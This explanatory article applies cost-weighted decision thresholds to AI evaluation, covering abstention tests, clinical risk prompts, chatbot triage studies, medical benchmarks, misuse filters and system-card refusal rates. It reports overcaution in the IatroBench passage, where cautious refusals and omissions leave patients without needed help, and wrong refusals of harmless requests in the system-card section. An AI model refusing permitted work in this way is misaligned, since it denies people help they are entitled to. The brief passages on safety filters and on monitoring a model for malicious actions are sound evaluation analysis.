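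Ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, were tested on 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 128 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and the full Diamond set of GPQA. They answered almost every question at every penalty, and their average stated confidence barely changed with the penalty. A second prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to avoid the penalty by abstaining when unsure, but this made almost no difference.

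Wang and colleagues then overruled the models' decisions by keeping an answer only if the stated confidence was at least λ/(1+λ) and counting everything else as an abstention. These are some results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1+λ, which keeps the loss from a wrong answer below 1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, rule applied from outside |
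|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The rule recovered between 0.31 and 0.69 for each of the ten models, but none scored above zero, so abstaining on every question would still have been better. GPT-5-nano came closest, mostly because its low stated confidence led the rule to discard nearly all its answers.

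Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know when they are unsure but fail to act on it. On these questions, it is doubtful that the models know when they are unsure. ECE was between 0.47 and 0.85, so their stated confidence was badly wrong, and the threshold rule can't correct that. The paper's measure of regret has the same weakness, because it judges each decision by the model's stated confidence. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models despite losing 0.79 per question. About half its decisions went against its stated confidence, but regret counts only the distance between that confidence and the threshold, and a model whose stated confidence averages 94% is seldom far from thresholds of 91% to 99%. The conclusion fits GPQA better, where ECE was as low as 0.06, most models already scored above zero, and applying the rule from outside the model raised scores by 0.02 to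 0.16 when averaged over all penalties.

These results seem to conflict with the *Nature* experiment a month later, in which Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. The two studies used different models, questions and wording. The examples in the *Nature* paper spell out when to abstain, and RiskEval's prompt did not. Both studies found that models answered far too often when errors were heavily penalized.

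Better wording doesn't seem to be enough for smaller models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), published in November, tested the wording from Kalai and colleagues on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using short factual questions. The models' abstention did not follow the stated threshold, even after an added line in the prompt made them abstain more often. Two models seemed able to apply a stated probability in a separate check, yet their abstention changed little when the threshold did. When the researchers sampled the models' decisions instead of taking the most likely output, the scores were still below those for always abstaining.

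The paper also found that the results depend on what counts as abstaining. For one model, RL-Zero General, a grader classed 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that counted only explicit declarations gave 1%. An abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without the counting rule. A rise in the rate also doesn't show that a model is taking the penalty into account, since the model may just have become more hesitant.

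None of these studies tested a large model released after February 2026, and newer ones may respond better. In the November paper, the larger model responded more in three of the model families, but only in the separate check.

### Telling a model which mistake is worse

The penalties so far concern a model's own answers, but a hospital would also want to tell a model how to weigh errors about patients. In September 2026, Liu, Ding and colleagues tried this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* with Qwen-2.5 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion).

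The experiment used 768 records from a public diabetes data set, rewritten as short descriptions with values such as age, glucose and body mass index. The model had to label each patient's risk of developing diabetes HIGH or LOW. The prompt also gave a cost ratio, which ranged from a miss being 20 times as bad as a false alarm to a false alarm being 20 times as bad as a miss. By the threshold rule, the model should answer HIGH at a risk of 33% or more if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and at about 5% or more if a miss is 20 times as bad.

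Liu and colleagues tested whether the relative probability of HIGH moved in the right direction when the stated costs changed. It should rise when the cost of a miss goes from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and fall when the cost of a false alarm rises by the same amount. They tried three phrasings of the same instruction with each model. Of the 12 combinations, only the two larger models with the original phrasing passed. That phrasing gave "the cost of a false negative" as a multiple of the cost of a false positive. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability moved in the right direction for 99.9% of patients when misses became more costly and for 79% when false alarms did.

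Both larger models failed when the prompt said that "a missed diagnosis" was a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert". With this wording, Qwen-2.5-32B became less likely to say HIGH as the prompt made misses more serious. In most of the failures, the model's answers shifted in the same direction whichever error had the larger number attached, as if it were reacting only to the number.

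The test checked only the direction of the change, so a model could pass while moving its threshold much too little. But the four models, all from 2024, had to produce the label without reasoning first, and a model that can write out the calculation may do better.

The models' internal activity contained the information they needed. A simple classifier using it could predict who had diabetes with an AUC of about 0.83, as good as ordinary statistical models on these data. The classifier could also identify which error the prompt described as worse, although in the early layers this partly reflects the different wording of the two kinds of prompt.

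When the prompt gave no error costs, the four models correctly flagged between 88% and 98% of the patients with diabetes and wrongly flagged between 51% and 72% of the others. All four were less likely to answer HIGH when the prompt described the two errors as equally bad. A hospital that adopts such a model without stating error costs gets whatever trade-off between missed cases and false alarms came out of training, as does someone who asks a chatbot whether to go to the emergency department.

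It is safer for the hospital to get a probability from the model, recalibrate it on local patients and apply the threshold in ordinary software. The cost ratio is then set in one line of code, where a change in phrasing can't alter it.

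## Missed emergencies and false alarms in chatbot triage

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a symptom needs a doctor wants *triage*, a judgement of how urgently a patient needs care. Advising too little urgency (*under-triage*) falsely reassures the patient, and advising too much (*over-triage*) raises a false alarm. Under-triage can kill a patient, while over-triage mostly wastes time, money and waiting-room space. But most tests of chatbot triage report error rates without weighing one error against the other.

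### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot feature for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had played the problem down or up, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance.

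The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians independently set the reference levels using clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring levels. The table shows results for the vignettes with one correct level, with counts calculated from the percentages in the paper's supplementary tables.

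| Care the patient needed | Answers | Correct | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 45 | – | 83 |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 119 | 8 | 1 |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 123 | 2 | 35 |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 31 | 33 | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, mostly by suggesting a scheduled appointment, and sent none of them to the emergency department. Without test results, which few people at home have, it over-triaged 95% of these patients, compared with 34% with test results.

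The 64 emergency answers come from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that changes in race, sex and circumstances had hardly altered the answers, so the 960 answers were not 960 separate tests. In response to an earlier comment from the same reviewer, the researchers had added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those answers right. Counting them, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The data fit that inference, but two scenarios are very little evidence for it.

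Results look much better on the vignettes with two acceptable levels, where 96% of answers were in the acceptable range. But when both a visit within 24–48 hours and the emergency department were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. Accuracy within a range doesn't show this tendency, because it counts both options as correct. If physicians can't decide between the two and a missed emergency is much worse than a needless trip, the threshold rule usually favours sending the patient to the emergency department.

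The same reasoning applies to the banner that links users to a suicide crisis line. Showing it to someone who doesn't need it does almost no harm, so the threshold for showing it should be close to zero. In tests with 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner never appeared for ten. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none when the prompt also included normal laboratory results.

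The prompt also asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100%. Confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared once the researchers compared answers to the same vignette. So a user couldn't have used the stated confidence to decide when to seek a second opinion.

Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, reported that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company keeps updating the model. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI had also said that the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people use it for triage regardless of the disclaimer. They add that real users leave out symptoms, so performance in practice is unlikely to be better.

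### What the answer format changed

Researchers can test the complaint about realism by changing the prompt. The original prompt demanded a single letter, told the model to use only the information in the message, and told it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. In March 2026 a group in Australia reported that this format had caused much of the failure. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and a later, larger one that complicates its result.

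The first experiment tested five models on 17 new scenarios. On the asthma case, each model answered 25 times in free text and 25 times by choosing a letter. In free text, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, the two Claude models still did so every time, but GPT-5.2 did so 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never.

The second experiment tested six models on the original study's 60 vignettes, without the variations in race and circumstances. The team rewrote the vignettes as messages a patient might send, and a physician checked that the facts and the urgency had not changed. Two language models then sorted the free-text answers into the four levels. The last column covers the four emergency vignettes behind the 52% figure.

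| Format | Accuracy, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter required | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style message, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, letter required | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, forcing the model to answer with a letter gave better results than free text. The first version of the paper said in its title that format, not model capability, drives triage failure, and the team has since withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation fixes triage failures. The measured failure rate on the same four cases can still range from 17% to 50% depending on the format.

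The free-text misses were also milder than the label suggests. For the diabetic patient without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The grading models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded this answer as "within 24–48 hours". A patient who follows that advice is much safer than one who waits two days, but both get the same score on the four-level scale.

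Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they haven't shown that its 52% was an artefact. Each format also produced new answers, so they can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it. Newer models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk answers, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

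In that study, ChatGPT-5.5 made 7 under-triage errors and 8 over-triage errors in 150 answers, Gemini made 14 and 10 in the same number of answers, and Grok made 20 and 11. ChatGPT-5.5 made the fewest errors of each kind and Grok made the most, so no cost ratio would change the ranking of the three models.

### Two thresholds in CARE-Bench

The errors follow a less regular pattern in *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a benchmark built from existing medical dialogues and consultations. The chatbot receives each case in stages, as a patient might reveal it, and gives advice at each stage. Models answer freely, and GPT-5.5 classifies each answer as asking for more information, suggesting self-care, recommending a non-urgent appointment, or recommending urgent care. The main test covers 269 stages and 11 models, with and without a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about the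 next step.

Hua and colleagues report errors at two thresholds. At the *professional-care threshold*, a miss is failing to recommend a clinician to a patient who needs one, and a false alarm is recommending one too soon or needlessly. At the *urgent-care threshold*, a miss is failing to recommend urgent care to a patient who needs it.

With the instruction, GPT-5.5 and HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, had almost the same macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four options (50.3 and 50.2). But GPT-5.5 missed 10% of urgent cases and wrongly escalated 17% of the others, while HuatuoGPT-o1 missed 57% and wrongly escalated 0.5%. The table converts the published rates to counts and computes the total cost, counting c for each false alarm and 1 − c for each miss. It also includes Claude Opus 4.7, which had a macro-F1 of 58.8, and a policy of always advising urgent care.

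| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | HuatuoGPT-o1 | Always urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed urgent cases, of 51 | 5 | 7 | 29 | 0 |
| False urgent alarms, of 218 | 36 | 18 | 1 | 218 |
| Cost at c = 0.02 (a miss is 49 times as bad) | 5.6 | 7.2 | 28.4 | 4.4 |
| Cost at c = 0.05 (19 times as bad) | 6.6 | 7.6 | 27.6 | 10.9 |
| Cost at c = 0.2 (4 times as bad) | 11.2 | 9.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |
| Cost at c = 0.5 (equally bad) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 109.0 |

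The ranking changes twice as misses become worse relative to false alarms. GPT-5.5 beats Opus when a missed urgent case is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and loses to it otherwise. HuatuoGPT-o1 beats GPT-5.5 only if a miss is less than about 1.5 times as bad, a ratio hardly anyone would accept for urgent care. The reversal between GPT-5.5 and Opus matters more, because reasonable people could put the ratio on either side of nine. But it rests on a difference of two missed cases, so this test can't show which of those two models is better for a user with a very low c.

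The test limited answers to 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, which may partly explain HuatuoGPT-o1's misses. Hua and colleagues estimate that 29% of this model's answers might have become correct with a higher limit.

The last column shows why any triage test should include a policy of always advising emergency care. Such a policy never misses an emergency, so a test that reports only missed emergencies would rank it first. It is the treat-everyone line of a decision curve. If a miss is more than about 36 times as bad as a false alarm, users would do better to always seek emergency care than to follow GPT-5.5's advice. For HuatuoGPT-o1, the threshold is about 7.5 times. CARE-Bench has a far higher share of urgent cases than a chatbot is likely to see, which makes this policy look better than it would in practice.

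At the professional-care threshold, GPT-5.5 missed 8 of the 146 cases that needed a clinician and unnecessarily referred 70 of the other 123. Gemini Pro missed 93 and unnecessarily referred 18. Referring everyone would be better than following GPT-5.5 if a missed case were more than about 6.6 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and better than following Gemini Pro if it were even 1.2 times as bad.

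In 74 of those 123 cases, the right response was to ask for more information. Averaged over the 11 models, the instructed versions did so in only a third of such cases, and most often recommended an appointment instead. A question, like the diagnostic test in Pauker and Kassirer's model, is worthwhile when it could change the advice, and answering it takes the patient only a few seconds. Scoring a premature referral as an ordinary false alarm penalizes the model for the unneeded visit but not for skipping the quicker step of asking a question.

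### Costs for more than two levels of care

Two thresholds show where errors occur, but a chatbot with four possible answers must choose among all of them at once. A *cost matrix* covers every answer by listing the cost of each piece of advice for each true level of need. The figures below are invented and scaled so that telling someone to see a doctor within weeks when they could have stayed at home has a cost of 1.

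| Care needed | Advice: home | Advice: within weeks | Advice: 24–48 hours | Advice: emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Within weeks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 24–48 hours | 20 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Emergency department | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 |

The best advice is the column with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of needing only home care, 15% of needing a doctor within weeks, 70% within 24–48 hours and 10% of needing the emergency department. Advising 24–48 hours has an expected cost of

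0.05 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 40 = 4.25,

and advising the emergency department has one of

0.05 × 6 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.70 × 4 = 3.85.

The patient should go to the emergency department, even though there is a 90% chance that the visit is unnecessary. The earlier threshold rule still applies to the choice between these two columns. Compared with a visit within 24–48 hours, the emergency department has a cost that is 4 higher for a patient without an emergency and 40 lower for a patient with one. The threshold is therefore 4/(4 + 40), or about 9%.

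The same matrix can score ChatGPT Health's 480 answers to the vignettes that have only one correct triage level. The calculation assumes that every error was off by one level, as most were. The last column shows the result if the asthma patient needed care within 24–48 hours rather than an emergency department.

| Policy | Missed emergencies | Total cost | Total cost if the asthma case was not an emergency |
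|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 33 | 1,584 | 480 |
| Always emergency department | 0 | 2,048 | 2,176 |
| Always 24–48 hours | 64 | 2,944 | 1,664 |

ChatGPT Health does slightly better than always advising the emergency department, but it would do worse if the penalty for a missed emergency were above about 54 instead of 40. Its 33 missed emergencies add 1,320 to its total penalty, while the 83 patients it needlessly sent to a doctor, its most frequent error, add only 83.

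Most of ChatGPT Health's total cost comes from one disputed scenario, in which an asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times and was still wheezing, but could speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay care for either of their two emergencies, but the physician who audited the replication's answers disagreed about this one. Relabelling it cuts the total cost by 70%, a larger effect than most plausible changes to the matrix would have. When missed emergencies are heavily penalized, the reference labels for the few emergencies need the closest checking.

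Models respond unreliably to stated costs, so it is safer to have ordinary software apply a cost matrix to a model's probabilities for the four triage levels. That requires a probability for each level, but this test collected only a letter answer and a single confidence figure.

### Benchmarks with built-in severity weights

Some medical benchmarks build the relative harm of errors into the score. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced NOHARM, which tests advice on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The benchmark lists possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could do severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that taking it could. In the same way, ratings of 8 and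 2 indicate moderate harm, and 7 and 3 indicate mild harm. Ratings of 4 to 6 indicate no clear verdict. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

Advice from the main models tested could have done severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for a "Do Nothing" baseline that recommends no action. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A benchmark that counted only harmful recommendations would have missed most of these errors and given the "Do Nothing" baseline a perfect score.

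The main score is harder to connect to a decision. It is an F1 in which severe errors weigh more than mild ones. Let A be the total weight of the appropriate actions a model recommends, B the weight of its inappropriate ones and O the weight of the appropriate actions it leaves out. If precision and recall use the same weights, then

F1 = 2A / (2A + B + O).

Now suppose the model considers one more action, which has probability p of being appropriate. Its weight is a if it is appropriate and b if it is not. Recommending it raises the score when

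p × a × (2 − F1) > (1 − p) × b × F1.

The score therefore doesn't apply the experts' weights a and b as given. It multiplies the weight of an omission by 2 − F1 and the weight of a wrong recommendation by F1. An omission counts three times as much as an equally severe wrong recommendation for a model with an F1 of 0.5, and 1.5 times as much for a model with an F1 of 0.8. As with ordinary F1, the trade-off depends on how good the model is, so a weighted F1 doesn't match any real decision. Adding B and O would at least keep the trade-off fixed.

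Even a plain sum would reflect only the harms that the raters considered. Wu and colleagues told them to rate medical harm to the patient and leave out financial costs and strain on the health system. That is reasonable when a specialist advises another doctor, but in triage it would leave out most of the harm from a false alarm, so always advising emergency care would look better than it should.

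*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) has 60 scenarios in which a cautious refusal could hurt someone, such as when a patient is running out of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Each answer gets separate scores for omission, from 0 to 4, and for commission, meaning harmful content, from 0 to 3. Gringras, a physician, also weighted each scenario by clinical urgency. Emergencies in which minutes matter have a weight of 4, mental health crises usually 3.5, and planning for the end of life usually 2.5. Control scenarios, where caution is the right answer, have a weight of 1.

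The benchmark multiplies the omission score by this weight. Gringras checked three hypotheses with and without the weights, and all three held both ways. This is only slightly reassuring, because the weights could hardly have changed much when a life-threatening emergency counts only 1.6 times as much as a conversation about advance care. The invented triage matrix, by contrast, penalizes sending an emergency patient home 100 times as heavily as sending a healthy one to a doctor.

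Reporting the scores separately lets readers apply their own trade-off. In Gringras's results, Claude Opus averaged 0.16 for commission and 0.79 for omission, and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 and 1.13. By these scores, GPT-5.2 is safer only if a point of commission harm is nearly five times as bad as a point of omission harm. This calculation assumes that each step on the scales is equally harmful, but a score of 4 may not be twice as bad as a 2. GPT-5.2's omission score also includes blank answers, nearly all of which had hit the length limit.

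The choice of grader mattered far more than the weights. Claude Opus graded the answers, including its own, under a detailed protocol, while Gemini 3 Flash used a simpler rubric. Of the 551 answers in which Opus found some harm from omission, Gemini gave 87% a score of zero. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras therefore blames the rubric, which gives at most 1 point to a refusal that refers the user to help they can act on.

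## Rare events, shifting base rates and small test samples

Urgent cases made up 19% of the stages in CARE-Bench, but many of the events people most want to catch are far rarer. Suppose a filter reads messages to a chatbot, and one in 10,000 asks for help with something seriously harmful. The filter catches 95% of these requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. A million messages would then divide as follows:

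| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. Someone who spent a day reviewing alarms might decide that the filter was useless. Accuracy could lead them to the same conclusion, because it is 99.0% with the filter and 99.99% without it.

Whether the filter is worth having depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is R times as bad, the net benefit per million messages is 95 − 9,999/R, in units of harmful requests stopped.

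| A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Filter | Block everything | Block nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5 | −9,899 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 85 | −900 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 94 | 0 | 0 |

The filter is better than no filter when a miss is more than 9,999/95, or about 105, times as bad as a false alarm. It is better than blocking every message until a miss is about 198,000 times as bad. Even an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 can be worth acting on, because it raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.94%.

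The cost ratio also affects which errors are most worth reducing. At a ratio of 1,000, halving the false alarms adds 5 to the net benefit, as much as catching the five missed requests would. At a ratio of 200, halving the false alarms adds 25, so it helps more than catching the missed requests.

Checking each alarm a second time can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes such a system for cybersecurity. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe escalates. Suppose a second check on the invented filter kept 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 90 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones would remain blocked, and the break-even ratio would fall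 from 105 to 5.5. But the second check would release nearly five harmful requests, so blocking on the first alarm would be better if a miss is more than 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

A developer can also make each false alarm less harmful. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, it goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user with a harmless question still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for the version with looser safeguards. Both measures lower c, which justifies a filter that blocks more readily.

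### How many clean trials are enough

The example assumed that someone knew the filter's error rates. For a rare failure, that knowledge takes a lot of testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1−p) = −3.0.

For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, which gives

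p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in 100 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator then needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure.

To show that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, evaluators must test it on harmful requests. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to collect 30 million ordinary messages to find 3,000 harmful ones. Reading the messages the filter let through is even less productive, since only one in 198,000 of those is harmful. Evaluators therefore write or gather harmful requests separately.

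The bound is stricter than the threshold rule because it compares c with the highest failure rate consistent with the data, while the threshold rule compares c with a probability of failure. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would, after n trials without a failure, put the chance of failure on the next trial at 1/(n+2). That chance falls to 1 in 1,000 after 998 trials, about a third as many as the bound requires. The bound doesn't depend on anyone's starting beliefs, but choosing 95% confidence still means choosing how much risk of wrongly clearing a system to accept.

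The bound also assumes the trials are independent. Anthropic's new test for influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online, has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If a model behaved well in all 160 conversations, the formula would give an upper bound of about 1.9%. But conversations from the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would have only 16 independent trials, and the bound would be 17%.

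Finally, undetected failures make the observed failure rate too low. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no overtly malicious actions. If a monitor detects only half of such actions, finding none in n cases gives a 95% upper bound on their rate of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

### Scores without a floor

Rare events cause a different problem for scores of probabilities such as log loss, which puts no limit on how much one prediction can count against a model. Suppose we test the filter on 10,000 ordinary messages, one of which is harmful. A calibrated version puts the probability of harm at 0.94% for flagged messages and 0.0005% for the rest. An overconfident version gives the rest a probability of one in a billion. For comparison, a third forecaster ignores the content and gives every message 0.01%. The table shows the total log loss for each.

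| Forecaster | Harmful message flagged | Harmful message missed |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated filter | 5.66 | 13.2 |
| Overconfident filter | 5.61 | 21.7 |
| 0.01% for every message | 10.2 | 10.2 |

The result depends almost entirely on one message. In 95 tests out of 100 the filter flags it, and the overconfident version scores 0.05 better. In the other five, the overconfident version scores 8.5 worse. A small test will therefore usually make the overconfident version look slightly better, and occasionally much worse.

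In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues point out that log loss gives weight to every possible base rate, a range too wide to be useful in medicine. For example, few users need a model to work at a base rate of one in a billion.

The Brier score limits the loss on any prediction to 1, but over a million messages the calibrated filter's score is less than 1% better than the constant forecast's. This is because most of the score's weight is on cost ratios far higher than anyone would use for such a filter. Limiting the range of cost ratios solves both problems. If log loss counts only ratios between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the loss on a miss is at most ln(100), or 4.6, however confident the filter was.

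### Correcting for a different base rate

When evaluators gather harmful requests separately, the event becomes far more common in the test than in use, and the probabilities need correcting. Bayes' rule splits the odds of an event into two factors: the odds before anyone looks at the case, which come from the base rate, and the strength of the evidence in the case itself. A new base rate changes only the first factor, so

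odds in use = odds in the test × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in the test).

Suppose half the messages in the test set were harmful, and the filter gives a message a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 in the test set and 1 to 9,999 in use, so the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.09%. Someone who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should block messages above a threshold of just under 0.1%, so they should let this one through. They should block a message that the filter puts at 95%, because its corrected probability is 0.19%. Without the correction, they would block every message that the filter put above 0.1%, probably including a great many harmless ones.

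If the melanoma clinic's model moved to a screening programme where one person in 200 had a melanoma, the same correction would lower its 20% predictions to 2.3% and its 65% predictions to 15%. At a threshold of 10%, the doctor should refer only the patients originally given 65%.

Evaluation scores need a matching adjustment, so Flores and colleagues weight each test case by the number of cases it represents in use. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless test messages, each false alarm represents about 1,000 false alarms per million messages, while each harmful request caught represents only a tenth of a request. Even if the test produces no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million messages, compared with 95 harmful requests caught. A test set for a rare event should therefore contain many more harmless cases than harmful ones.

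### When nobody knows the base rate

The base rate a model will face in use is often unknown. Flores and colleagues ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible rates, keep the cost ratio fixed, and average net benefit over that range. They spread the rates evenly on the log-odds scale because a condition can be ten or a hundred times as common in one population as in another. For a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this puts about half the weight on rates below 1 in 1,000 and half on rates above it.

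This leads to a simple score because changing the base rate has the same effect as changing the threshold. For the message with a 90% chance in the balanced test, a user with a ratio of 1,000 should block it if the base rate is above about 1 in 9,000 and let it through otherwise. A range of base rates is therefore equivalent to a range of thresholds, and the average becomes a log score limited to that range. Since each case has its own loss, an evaluator can estimate the score's uncertainty by resampling the cases.

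An average of net benefit still leans towards the highest base rates, where there are more events to catch. The original filter has a fixed detection rate of 95% and a fixed false alarm rate of 1%. With a cost ratio of 1,000 and base rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, its average net benefit is 194 per million messages, more than twice the 85 at the middle rate of 1 in 10,000. Rates above the middle account for 93% of the total. At rates below about 1 in 95,000, the filter does more harm than good, which the average doesn't show but a plot of net benefit against the base rate would.

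Once the filter is running, the number of alarms is a poor guide to the base rate. If harmful requests became ten times as common, alarms would rise only from 10,094 to 10,940 per million, and a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would cause a similar increase. Checking a sample of alarms works better, because about 9 of every 1,000 flagged messages would be harmful at the lower base rate and 87 at the higher one.

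All these corrections assume that cases of each kind look the same in both places and only their proportions differ. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable when the condition causes the features, as an infection causes a rash. It is less reasonable when the features precede the outcome, as in a forecast of how long a patient will survive. The assumption can also fail for a diagnosis. Melanomas found in screening may be smaller and at an earlier stage than those seen in a clinic, and the model will then catch fewer of them than the corrected figures suggest.

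The demonstration by Flores and colleagues fits the assumption imperfectly because it predicts which intensive care patients will die in hospital. The model had a noticeably higher AUC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. Flores and colleagues use a score that puts both differences in the same units, so that readers can compare them. They also warn that the public dataset is too small to generalise from. About 10% of the patients died and about 10% were African American, so if the death rates were similar, only about one patient in 100 was an African American patient who died.

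### Misuse tests in system cards

AI companies publish *system cards*, reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic reports two error rates for single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. They are the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully and the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that it refused. The table gives both rates for the bare model that developers access and for the claude.ai website, which adds written instructions.

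| Model | Harmful answers, bare model | Wrong refusals, bare model | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Wrong refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |

On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 has lower rates of both harmful answers and wrong refusals than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so it ranks first however the two errors are weighted. The value of the website's instructions does depend on the weighting. For Fable 5.1, they reduce harmful answers by 4.86 percentage points and increase wrong refusals by 0.34 points. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the instructions would prevent about five harmful answers per million requests and add about 3,400 wrong refusals. They would then be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were at least 700 times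 as bad as a wrong refusal.

That figure is almost certainly too high, because the calculation treats every harmless message as if it were on a sensitive subject. If only one in 100 harmless messages were on a sensitive subject, and the model never refused the others, the instructions would cause 34 extra refusals and the break-even ratio would be 7. Calculating a net benefit from the published rates requires knowing how common sensitive but harmless requests are.

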